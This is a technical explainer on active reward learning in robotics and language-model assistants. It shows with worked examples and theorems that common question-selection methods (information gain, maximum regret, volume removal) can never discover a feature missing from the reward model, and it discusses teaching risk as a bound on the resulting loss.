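# Learning What People Want by Asking Questions When the Reward Model Leaves Out Something That Matters

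## How a system learns a reward by asking questions

Reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning for inferring what a person wants from their choices, demonstrations or interventions. People use it because objectives are hard to write down directly. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a hand-written objective needs a precise number for every state and action, and that people are very bad at quantifying the strength of their preferences precisely. In active reward learning, the system also chooses what to ask. It usually shows the person two possible behaviours, asks which is better, and uses the answer to choose the next question. Researchers have built such systems for robot arms, self-driving cars and, more recently, assistants that run on language models.

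Most of these systems use a list of considerations written in advance. They choose questions based on how the answers would change the weights on that list. A person may well care about something that isn't on the list, but the usual way of choosing questions doesn't direct the system to ask about it.

### Features, weights and belief

Take a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. One complete movement from start to finish is a trajectory, written ξ. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use four features for almost exactly this task: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The system adds up each feature over all the moments of a trajectory, which gives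 a list of totals φ(ξ). The reward is a weighted sum of those totals:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

A large positive weight on laptop distance means the person cares a lot about keeping the mug away from the laptop, and a weight of zero means they don't care. The system's hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions it can represent. Here it contains one reward function for each possible list of weights w.

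The linear form is still standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for every kind of human input it covers. The form is less restrictive than it looks, because a single feature can be a complicated function of the scene. The stronger assumption is that the list of features is complete. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) explicitly takes the features as given, so that the robot "must simply learn the human's weights".

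The system does not know w, so it keeps a belief b(w), a probability distribution over the possible weights. Each new piece of human input changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(w) ∝ P(input | w) · b(w)

For each candidate w, the system computes how likely a person with those weights would have been to give this input and multiplies the candidate's old probability by that number. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This shifts probability from candidates that predicted the input badly to those that predicted it well, but only among candidates already in the hypothesis space.

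### Comparisons

To apply the rule, the system needs a model of how people answer. Nobody picks the better option every time, least of all when the options are close. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, a question that no passenger could usefully answer. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B depend on the gap between their rewards:

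P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how noisy the person's answers are in the model. At β = 0, every answer is a coin flip. As β grows, the probability that the person picks the option with the higher reward approaches 1.

A small example shows the update at work. Suppose the robot has only two features, laptop clearance and person clearance, and two candidate lists of weights. One puts the laptop first, w = (0.8, 0.2), and the other puts the person first, w = (0.2, 0.8). The robot can take two routes:

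| Route | Laptop clearance | Person clearance | Reward if the laptop comes first | Reward if the person comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide of the laptop | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B, wide of the person | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The belief starts at 50% for each candidate. The robot shows both routes, and the person picks A. With β = 1, someone who puts the laptop first would pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.2), about 0.77, and someone who puts the person first would pick it with probability 0.23. The belief in the laptop-first weights therefore rises to 77%, and then to 92% if the person gives the same answer again. With β = 5, a single answer would have raised it above 99%, and with β = 0 it would stay at 50% however many answers the person gave. Designers usually fix β in advance, although some methods infer it along with the weights.

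A comparison gives information only about the features that differ between the two trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that crosses a room to reach a goal. One route goes over a rug and the other goes around it. Both routes reach the goal, so the person's choice between them gives information only about the rug.

### Demonstrations and corrections

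People can also teach without answering a question. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand. In a correction, the person intervenes while the robot is moving.

Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers all of these. It treats any human input as a noisy choice c from some set of options, where R(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for:

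P(c | w) = exp(β R(c)) / (sum of exp(β R(c′)) over every option c′)

This is the Boltzmann model, and with two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula above. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. The person never sees that set written out, so the designer has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

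A demonstration carries much more information than the answer to a two-way comparison, which carries at most one bit. But people often give clumsy demonstrations, especially with a robot arm that has many joints. Bıyık and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations first and then use comparisons to settle the details of the reward. They prove that, under the Boltzmann model and with questions chosen for the information they yield, starting with demonstrations never provides less information than starting with comparisons.

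For corrections, the standard treatment comes from Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Their robot carries a mug too high above a table, and the person pushes the arm down. Older controllers treated such a push as a disturbance and returned to the original path as soon as the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence about the weights. The robot first works out the whole trajectory that the push implies, by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly to fit. It then shifts its weights in proportion to the difference in features between the two paths:

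new w = old w + α(φ(implied path) − φ(planned path))

Here α is a step size. If the implied path stays farther from the person, the robot increases the weight on distance to the person and replans immediately. In a user study with three tasks (keeping a cup upright, staying near the table, avoiding a laptop), participants spent less effort and less time pushing when the robot learned this way. Bajcsy and colleagues also assume that the robot already has the relevant features for each task.

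### Why ask only what could change behaviour

Questions take up a person's time, so a system should choose them carefully. Much of its uncertainty about w doesn't affect what the robot does, so the obvious policy of asking whatever would most reduce that uncertainty can waste questions. Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights to either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.3). Route A is best under both, so finding out which is correct would not change the route.

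The underlying idea is the value of information, which *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) credits to work by Howard in 1966. According to that paper, knowledge that does not change an agent's policy does not change its future rewards. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this idea to questions. If every plausibly optimal policy visits a state about equally often, learning that state's reward does not help to choose between the policies, so a query about it is wasted.

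Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, sampled 3,000 random lists of weights for a simulated self-driving car. The samples were spread evenly in their distance from the user's true weights, but they fell into a few clumps when measured by how much worse the resulting driving was for the user. Many different weights therefore produced practically the same driving. This is only one simulated scenario, but the reason is fairly general. A planner picks the best available path, and a small change in the weights often doesn't change which path is best.

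The quantity that captures this is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the person's real one. If the person puts the laptop first and the robot wrongly takes route B, the regret is 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2. (Wilde and colleagues define it as a ratio of costs. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write it as a difference, as here.)

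A system estimates its regret from its own hypotheses, because computing its real regret would require knowing the true reward. Before the first answer in the mug example, each route has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the estimated regret is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. After one answer, the robot takes the favoured route, which has a 23% chance of being wrong, and the estimate drops to 0.28. The question therefore reduces estimated regret by about 0.32 units of reward, and the robot should ask it if the burden of answering is smaller than that. A decision-relevant query is a question chosen because its answer could change the selected behaviour.

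*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model assistants. Its assistant asks a question only when the expected value of asking, minus the burden on the user, exceeds the expected value of acting at once. On a household-planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about one fifth as many questions as that model. It also did somewhat better than an assistant that always asked. Language models simulated the users, so the result shows that the selection rule works but is weaker evidence about how real people would respond.

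What counts as decision-relevant depends on the decisions the designer has in mind. Ellis and colleagues note that a reward learned in a simulator may later be used on a real robot. Different trajectories are possible there, so a weight that made no difference in the simulator may start to matter. They let the designer specify what kind of agreement between rewards matters, such as ranking trajectories in the same order.

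Since the true reward is unavailable, Ellis and colleagues treat each candidate in the belief as the true reward and average over the candidates. Like any estimate of this sort, theirs assumes that some candidate predicts the person's answers about as well as the true reward would. They call the assumption mild, which is fair when the feature list is complete. Regan and Boutilier take the worst case over a set of possible rewards instead of an average, but their guarantee has the same limit, because it covers only the rewards in that set.

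### Uncertain, underspecified and missing features

A robot that passes too close to the laptop may be doing so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

In the simplest case, the reward model includes laptop distance as a feature, but the feature's weight is uncertain. The system can measure this uncertainty from the spread of its belief about the weight, and ordinary questions can reduce it.

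An underspecified feature is also in the model, but the person's teaching has left its weight unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who demonstrates how to carry the cup and concentrates on keeping it upright and avoiding collisions. The person also cares about the distance to the laptop, but that distance varies from one demonstration to the next. Their model gives each feature its own noise setting βᵢ, so that a demonstration depends on the products βᵢwᵢ. If the product for laptop distance is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whether the person is indifferent to it (wᵢ near zero) or wasn't paying attention to it (βᵢ near zero).

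A standard learner uses one β for all features and treats inconsistent behaviour on a feature as a sign that the person doesn't care about it. It can therefore become fairly confident, wrongly, that the feature's weight is near zero, and its first questions then go towards correcting that mistake. In simulations for their follow-up paper, Merker and colleagues made two changes before the robot asked anything. They erased what the demonstrations had implied about the underspecified features, and they pulled the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. After five questions, the robot recovered 13% more reward on average than the standard method. Making only the second change helped less, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding a misleading belief.

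A missing feature is something the person cares about that no reward in the hypothesis space can express. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who wants a robot to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for distance to the table. The person's true reward then lies outside the hypothesis space, which is called misspecification. Tracking uncertainty carefully does not help, because the robot's belief assigns probability only to the hypotheses in the space, not to the possibility that all of them are wrong. Designers can't simply list more features either. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, consider it impossible to specify in advance every feature that users might care about in real-world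 tasks.

In the mug example, suppose the robot has correctly settled on the laptop-first weights and takes route A. It can carry the mug high or low along that route. The model's two features are the same either way, so it assigns both versions a reward of 2.6. But the person also values a low path, which makes the low version worth 1.0 more to them. If the robot happens to carry the mug high, its real regret is 1.0, but its estimated regret is zero.

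## Why questions chosen by regret never reach a missing feature

The robot could learn from a single question that it is carrying the mug too high. The question would show the person two versions of route A, one with a high path and one with a low path, and ask which is better. Most standard methods for choosing questions give this one the lowest possible score. One older method gives it the highest score, but the robot then learns nothing from the answer.

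### How the methods score a question

Maximum-regret selection, which Wilde and colleagues proposed, looks for the most costly mix-up between two candidates. The robot first draws a sample of candidate weights, and a planner finds the best trajectory for each. For every pair of candidates, the robot works out how much reward it would lose by following the trajectory that is best for one when the other is true. It adds the losses in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two candidates. Ellis and colleagues write the score like this, where ξ₁ is the best trajectory under weights w₁ and ξ₂ is the best under w₂:

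score = b(w₁) · b(w₂) · [R₁(ξ₁) − R₁(ξ₂) + R₂(ξ₂) − R₂(ξ₁)]

The robot shows the person the two trajectories from the highest-scoring pair, updates its belief and repeats. In the mug example, mistaking either candidate for the other gives a regret of 1.2, so the question "A or B?" starts with a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.4 = 0.6. After the person picks A once, the score falls to about 0.43, because the person-first weights have become less likely.

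This score is a shortcut because it doesn't calculate how much the answer would reduce estimated regret. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) does that longer calculation for an exploring robot. For each label a person might give to an observation, the robot checks how much better its new trajectory would be than the old one.

Information gain instead measures how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) write it as a difference between two entropies. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For a question with two possible answers, it ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a coin flip).

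information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, which reflects how hard the person finds the choice. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. For "A or B?" in the mug example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is about 0.78, so the question is worth about 0.22 bits. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's time, and they prove that the robot should stop asking once no question is worth more than its penalty.

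Information gain also counts uncertainty that has no effect on behaviour. The behaviour-based method of Ellis and colleagues avoids this with a function f, which measures how far two rewards agree in the way that the designer cares about. The robot considers each possible answer, updates its belief accordingly and computes how well two rewards drawn at random from the new belief would agree on average. It asks the question with the highest expected agreement:

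score(Q) = Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

Here E is an average over the current belief, with w and w′ drawn independently. Information gain is a special case, with a particular choice of f. If f compares rankings, questions stop helping once every remaining candidate ranks trajectories the same way.

### Why the high-or-low question scores zero

All of these scores use only the belief over the weights, the modelled features of the trajectories and the model of how people answer. Suppose two trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ agree on every modelled feature, so that φ(ξ₁) = φ(ξ₂). The high and low versions of route A are such a pair. Then for every candidate w in the hypothesis space:

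R(ξ₁) = w·φ(ξ₁) = w·φ(ξ₂) = R(ξ₂)

The reward gap is zero, so under the Bradley-Terry model every candidate predicts the same answer probability:

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 1/2

This holds for any w and any β. Suppose the person now picks ξ₁. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate by 1/2, and rescaling multiplies them all by 2 again:

b′(w) = (1/2 · b(w)) / (1/2) = b(w)

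The same happens if the person picks ξ₂. Neither answer can move the belief, and the scores follow from that:

- Information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. It can never be negative, so this is the lowest possible value.
- In the maximum-regret score, the four terms in the bracket cancel. In the longer calculation, an unchanged belief leads to an unchanged trajectory, so the expected improvement is zero as well.
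- In the score of Ellis and colleagues, the factor 1/2 comes out of the averages and what remains is the expected agreement under the current belief, which is what the robot has without asking.

If the question costs the person any time at all, its net value is negative.

The argument works for any reward that depends on a trajectory only through the modelled features, and for any answer model that depends only on those rewards, so it isn't limited to linear rewards or Bradley-Terry. It also holds approximately when two trajectories differ only slightly in their modelled features, because every candidate reward then predicts something close to a coin flip, and information gain shrinks roughly with the square of the difference.

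Someone testing for a missing feature would design exactly this kind of question, holding every feature on the list fixed and varying the one they suspected was missing. But the robot ranks a question lower the better it isolates the missing feature.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that when the model is wrong, information gain may favour experiments that look informative under that model but turn out not to be. It proposes setting a limit on how far reality may depart from the model, and scoring each experiment by the information it would yield in the worst case within that limit. This guards against questions that the robot overrates, but a missing feature leads the robot to underrate a question. Because the original model is one of the cases considered, the worst-case score can't be higher than the original score, so a question that scored zero still scores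 zero.

Telling people which features to focus on makes more questions uninformative. Merker and colleagues pair each question with an explanation that names the underspecified features and asks the person to focus on them. The robot then assumes that the answer depends only on those features, so it learns nothing from a choice between two trajectories that match on them, even if the trajectories differ in other modelled features. In a study with 12 participants, the explanations significantly improved the reward that the robot learned. But if people follow the instruction, anything the explanation doesn't name is also less likely to influence their answers.

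### Volume removal asks the question and learns nothing

The exception is volume removal, which was popular before information gain. It picks the question expected to remove the most probability from the belief before rescaling, by maximising the average of 1 − P(answer | w). With two options, this average can't exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 when both answers are equally likely under every candidate w. Bıyık and colleagues used this to prove that asking the person to compare two identical trajectories is an optimal question under volume removal.

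The proof uses only the predicted probabilities, so it also covers trajectories that look different to a person but have the same modelled features. In the mug example, "A or B?" scores about 0.36 under volume removal and "high or low?" scores 0.5. A robot using volume removal could therefore ask "high or low?", which the other methods avoid.

The person would answer "low", and the robot would halve the probability of every candidate, which is the volume the answer removes. Rescaling would then restore the old belief exactly, and the robot would keep carrying the mug high. A missing feature therefore causes two separate problems: the robot has no reason to ask about it and no way to represent the answer.

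In practice, volume removal doesn't always ask such questions. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search often settles on a more informative question that scores nearly as well. In their user studies, participants did report more pairs that they couldn't tell apart under volume removal than under information gain, and the difference was significant in two of the three tasks. Avoiding these pairs is a clear improvement for someone who wants to learn the weights on a complete list of features, but it also removes the one standard method that might show the person a missing feature on its own.

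Letting people answer "about equal" doesn't fix the update. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues test, that answer to a matched pair has the same probability under every candidate, about 46% with their settings. So even if the person insisted that the two paths were not equal, the belief wouldn't change.

### Three routes

The robot can still show the person trajectories that differ in a feature missing from its list, as long as they also differ in one that is on it. The missing feature then influences the person's answer, but the robot attributes that influence to something else.

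A robot can take three routes across a room. The person cares about time, exposure of the laptop and nearness to a person, with true weights of −1, −2 and −4. The robot's model leaves out nearness. It fixes the weight on time at its true value, −1, and assigns equal probability to two possible weights for the laptop, −0.5 and −2.

| Route | Time | Laptop exposure | Nearness to person | True reward | Robot's estimate if the laptop weight is −0.5 | Robot's estimate if the laptop weight is −2 |
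|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Route C is best. The robot can't tell B from C, so "B or C?" scores zero. The questions "A or B?" and "A or C?" look identical to it, and both get a maximum-regret score of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.375. Which one it asks depends on how the planner breaks ties. This example assumes that the person always picks the route with the higher true reward and the robot takes the answer at face value.

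Suppose the robot asks "A or C?" and the person picks C. A laptop weight of −0.5 would have made A better, so the robot rules out that weight and settles on −2, the correct value. It now considers B and C equally good. If it takes B, it passes close to the person and gets −6 instead of −2, a loss of 4. If it flips a coin to choose between them, it loses 2 on average.

Suppose the robot asks "A or B?" instead. The person picks A because B passes too close to them. The robot can't represent that reason, so it can only explain the choice by concluding that the laptop doesn't matter much. It rules out a laptop weight of −2 and settles on the wrong one. It then takes A and gets a reward of −3 instead of −2, a loss of 1. It will also use the wrong laptop weight in other tasks, including ones with nobody in the room.

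Before the question, the robot's estimated regret was 0.25, because it would have taken B or C with a 50% chance of losing 0.5. Afterwards its estimated regret is zero in both cases. No further question has value under any of the scores, so the robot stops asking. The robot that learned the laptop weight correctly risks the larger loss.

The sizes of these losses come from numbers picked for the example, and how large they can get in general depends on how much the routes can differ in the missing feature. The assumption of perfectly reliable answers also matters. A robot that allowed for mistakes would ask more than once, and it might ask both "A or B?" and "A or C?". If it did, it would get different answers to what looks like the same question, which could be a clue that something is missing. With the usual answer models, the robot would treat this conflict as noise. Wilde and colleagues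 mention features outside the model as one reason people's answers may not fit it. They handle this with a fixed probability that an answer is wrong, set at 15% in their simulations.

### Whether aiming at behaviour makes lucky discoveries rarer

Someone watching two trajectories may happen to notice something the designer forgot and complain about it. Such complaints could partly make up for a selection method that never targets missing features, but there are a few reasons to think they are less common when questions target behaviour instead of all the weights.

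Behaviour-based questions can draw on a narrower range of trajectories. Wilde and colleagues only ever show paths that are optimal for some candidate weights. In their driving simulations, they computed the best paths for 200 sampled weights, which gave 40,000 possible pairs, while the information-gain method chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. In a navigation task, the sampled weights led to between 5 and 32 distinct paths. Random paths vary in all sorts of ways, including ways that nobody modelled. A planner that optimises the modelled features has no reason to vary anything else, although unmodelled features may change along with the modelled ones. (The narrower range is a property of this particular method. Ellis and colleagues can score any pair.)

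Maximum-regret questions also tend to have one option that is clearly better on the modelled features. In the driving simulation, simulated users picked the higher-reward option with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% for information gain. Reliable answers help the robot learn the weights of the modelled features, but the larger the reward gap between the options, the more a missing feature has to matter before it changes the person's choice. A robot that asks only until its candidates lead to the same behaviour will also often ask fewer questions, which leaves fewer chances for one to reveal a missing feature by accident.

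However, the robot might really take the paths that Wilde and colleagues show. A person who sees the robot's preferred path pass right next to them learns something directly relevant, whereas an oddity in a random path may never come up again. On balance, lucky discoveries probably become rarer, but this is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these experiments measured it.

Nearly all of the experiments keep unlisted features out, so they could hardly have shown what happens when a feature is missing. Ellis and colleagues tested their method on real comments from a veterinary forum on Reddit, but they simulated the readers as random weights on a list of text measures such as sentiment and readability. The experiment therefore could not include a reader who cared whether the advice was correct. Studies with real people have a milder form of this problem. Bıyık and colleagues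 first asked participants to rank the listed features, to encourage consistent answers, and Merker and colleagues told participants the four objectives of the task. These choices are sensible for measuring how quickly a robot learns known weights, but they steer people away from anything else they might care about.

The closest evidence comes from *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which studies choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. People may well make such choices using considerations that the survey leaves out. In one simulation, the simulated people used more features than the learner could represent. As more features were missing, the learner predicted new choices less accurately, and carefully chosen questions had a smaller advantage over random ones after 30 comparisons. One of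 the two selection methods tested was a form of information gain. The result shows that good question selection doesn't compensate for a missing feature. Keswani and colleagues measured the accuracy of predictions, not whether anyone noticed the gap, so we can't conclude that random questions are better at revealing one.

### Whether a neural network removes the problem

One might object that the problem comes from using a short list of hand-written features, and that a neural network could instead learn what matters from the raw scene.

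A more flexible model does help if the robot has the right inputs but combines them in too simple a way. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained a network on raw maps of where objects were, without the distance features that determined the true reward. With enough demonstrations, it performed nearly as well as a model that was given those features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared two reward models on actively chosen questions in a simulated human-robot system. The linear model stopped improving before its error in predicting preferences fell below 10%, while a Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships, kept improving.

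A neural network doesn't help with inputs it never receives. The proof above still holds with the network's input x(ξ) in place of the feature list φ(ξ). If two trajectories produce the same input, the network gives them the same reward whatever its parameters are, so every version of it predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either one. If the camera shows the table but not the person, nearness to the person is missing from the model, just as it is when the feature list omits it.

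*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows how badly this can turn out in one task, where a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model could observe everything the preferences depended on, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the model couldn't observe some of it, including the food, success fell to 4%. The robot had learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on the relevant inputs it did have, and some weight on a joint angle and parts of the robot's actions that had nothing to do with the true reward. The same mistake happened with "A or B?", where the robot attributed the person's dislike of route B to the laptop weight, but here the model had many more inputs that it could mistake for the cause.

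When the inputs contain the necessary information, the difficulty is getting enough of the right data. A flexible model can fit the same answers in many different ways, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) argues that a robot needs a very large and diverse set of examples to tell these apart. This is a particular problem for active learning, which aims to ask few questions. If the training data never shows cups at different heights with other things equal, the network has little basis for learning that height matters.

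In principle, question selection could help here. If height is among the inputs but the data contain no information about it, differently trained networks may disagree about height, and a method that looks for disagreement would give "high or low?" a positive score. This is an advantage over a fixed feature list. But practical systems often restrict what can vary once the questions begin. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a network on an initial set of answers and records how its parameters move during training. It then represents uncertainty only along the main directions of that movement, so questions can't take the reward outside the space determined by the initial data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which chooses comparisons between answers written by language models, trains only a set of small networks on top of a fixed, pre-trained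 language model. Those networks can use only the distinctions that the fixed model encodes.

ActiveUltraFeedback measures uncertainty by how much the small networks disagree, so it can't reveal an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that reward models with related data and architectures can make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing questions by disagreement did no better than random choice for language reward models. If every network has learned to ignore the height of the cup, they all give the high and low paths the same reward, and "high or low?" is again worth nothing, even though height is among their inputs.

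## How much a missing feature can cost

The robot can safely ignore a missing feature if the person hardly cares about it, or if it is the same in everything the robot might do. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) combines these two factors into a limit on how much reward the robot can lose. The paper measures how much the person cares about what is missing with a number from 0 to 1, called teaching risk.

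### Teaching risk

Their learner imitates demonstrations instead of asking questions, but the measure makes sense for any learner with an incomplete list of features. The true reward in a state s is w*·φ(s), where the true weights w* are scaled to length 1. The learner sees A·φ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix. In the simplest case, A deletes some features. It can also merge them, for example by showing the learner only the sum of two.

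If A·v = 0 for some direction v, the learner can't see any change in the features along v. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the projection of w* onto these invisible directions, which is the same as:

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v over all v with A·v = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk ranges from 0, when the learner misses nothing that matters to the person, to 1, when it misses everything the person cares about.

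In the three-route example, the true weights on time, laptop exposure and nearness to the person were −1, −2 and −4. The weight vector has length √(1 + 4 + 16) = √21, and the model leaves out only nearness, so the teaching risk is 4/√21, or about 0.87. If the model had left out only time instead, the risk would have been 1/√21, or about 0.22.

To get from the risk to a loss, write μ(π) for the feature totals that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) collects on average, with later steps counting for less. If two policies have the same totals in the features that the learner sees, then:

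|true reward of π₁ − true reward of π₂| ≤ ρ · ‖μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)‖

Routes B and C reach this limit exactly because they differ only in nearness, the feature missing from the robot's reward model. They differ by one unit, so the right-hand side is 0.87 × 1. Their true rewards differ by 4, which is also 0.87 once the weights are scaled to length 1.

Teaching risk depends on the units of the features. If the designer measured nearness in units half as large, route B would score 2 on nearness and the weight would be −2. The risk would fall to 2/3, but the loss from taking B would still be 4. Teaching risk is therefore useful for comparing feature lists for the same person and task, but much less so as a general score of how dangerous a model is.

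### A perfect demonstration can lead to the worst policy

Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. Each cell has a feature that records whether the agent is there, but the learner sees only the central cell's feature. That cell has a reward of zero, so the teaching risk is 1.

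The best policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Even if the teacher demonstrates this perfectly, the learner sees only when the agent visits the centre. The mirror-image policy, which goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, produces the same pattern of visits. The learner may therefore match everything it sees in the demonstration and still end up with the worst policy available.

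The teacher can reduce the possible loss by demonstrating a worse but more cautious policy, which is to go to the centre and alternate between cells 3 and 4. The learner can only confuse this with alternating between cells 2 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy has an average reward of about 6.2 and its mirror image −6.2, while the cautious policy has 2.1 and its mirror image −2.1. This only helps if the teacher knows what the learner can't see. *Learner-aware Teaching* by Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) develops the idea for learners with their own preferences, which can reflect a mismatched view of the world. Teachers who took these preferences into account did significantly better than teachers who demonstrated the optimal policy.

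### What the theorems guarantee

A real learner will match the demonstrations only approximately. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers this case. If the visible totals of teacher and learner differ by less than ε, then:

gap in true reward < ε/σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π)

Here diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction perpendicular to the invisible ones, and it equals 1 if A only deletes features. The proof splits the difference between the two policies into visible and invisible parts. The visible part is small because the learner has nearly matched it. The invisible part can be as large as the environment allows, but it affects the reward only in proportion to ρ.

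When ρ is small, the theorem shows that imitation works even though the learner can't see every feature. When ρ is large, the bound can be very loose. In the three-route example, the largest distance is √3, between A and B, so even for a nearly perfect match the bound on the loss is 6.9 in the original units, while the real gap between B and C is 4. The bound is looser still for a robot that misreads the answer to "A or B?" and takes route A. Its visible totals don't match those of the best route at all, so the bound is about 13, while the real loss is 1.

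By Proposition 1, if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can form, except the zero reward, under which all policies tie. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. Each point on such a boundary has only one direction that points straight outwards, and a policy at that point is optimal for a nonzero reward only if the reward's weights point in that direction. At the best policy, this direction is w*. Because w* has a component in the invisible directions, which the learner's rewards all lack, none of them can match it.

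Where Proposition 1 holds, the best path isn't optimal for any candidate reward. Active learning with maximum-regret selection therefore never shows the person that path, so they can't choose it.

The smoothness assumption matters because, with finitely many states and actions, the achievable totals form a shape with flat faces and corners, and many different rewards can share an optimum at a corner. For example, Route C is the best route and also ties for best under a laptop weight of −2, even though the teaching risk is 0.87. So in small problems, the best policy may well look optimal to the learner, but a bad policy may also look optimal.

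Theorem 2 limits how bad the best policy can look. For at least one reward with unit-length weights that the learner can represent, the best policy falls short of the apparent optimum by no more than:

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any direction. This goes to zero as the risk does, so with a small risk the best policy looks nearly optimal under some reward. As the risk approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. For the three routes it is about 3.1, which guarantees nothing, because no two routes can differ by more than √2 under any such reward.

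### Choosing which feature to reveal

Since demonstrations alone can't guarantee a good result, Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features to the learner's list. For a car, this might mean installing a sensor. The teacher must choose from a fixed set of features, because otherwise it could reveal the whole true reward as a single feature and reduce the risk to zero. In each round, the teacher calculates how much risk would remain after each possible addition and reveals the feature that leaves the least. The learner then trains again on the demonstrations with the longer list. The process ends when the learner performs well enough or the teacher reaches a limit on the number of features.

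If the robot's model had left out both laptop exposure and nearness, the risk would be about 0.98. Revealing laptop exposure would reduce it to 0.87 and revealing nearness to 0.44, so the teacher would start with nearness.

Haug and colleagues tested the method on simulated 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks, each with a random reward. In 100 runs with 70 teachable features, it did significantly better than revealing features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with each remaining feature in turn and picks the one that leads to the best performance. But that method is much slower and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns. On a smaller grid with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, the teacher usually revealed one of those first.

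The same experiments show how pessimistic the bound is. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many high-risk learners still did well. This was especially common when the future counted for almost as much as the present, because a learner then needed to find only one good area, even a distant one.

All of this depends on a teacher who knows the true weights, the environment and what the learner can see. The learner can't calculate its own risk, because the risk depends on the true weights of the features it can't see. Suppose a second person has the same weights as the first on time and laptop exposure but doesn't mind the robot coming close. If the robot asks them "A or C?", both answer C. The robot ends up with the same belief in both cases and estimates its regret as zero, but the teaching risk is 0.87 for the first person and 0 for the second.

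### When sacrificing the missing feature pays

In the three-route example, the robot comes too close to the person only if it happens to pick that route when breaking a tie. If coming close also saved a little time, the robot would do it every time.

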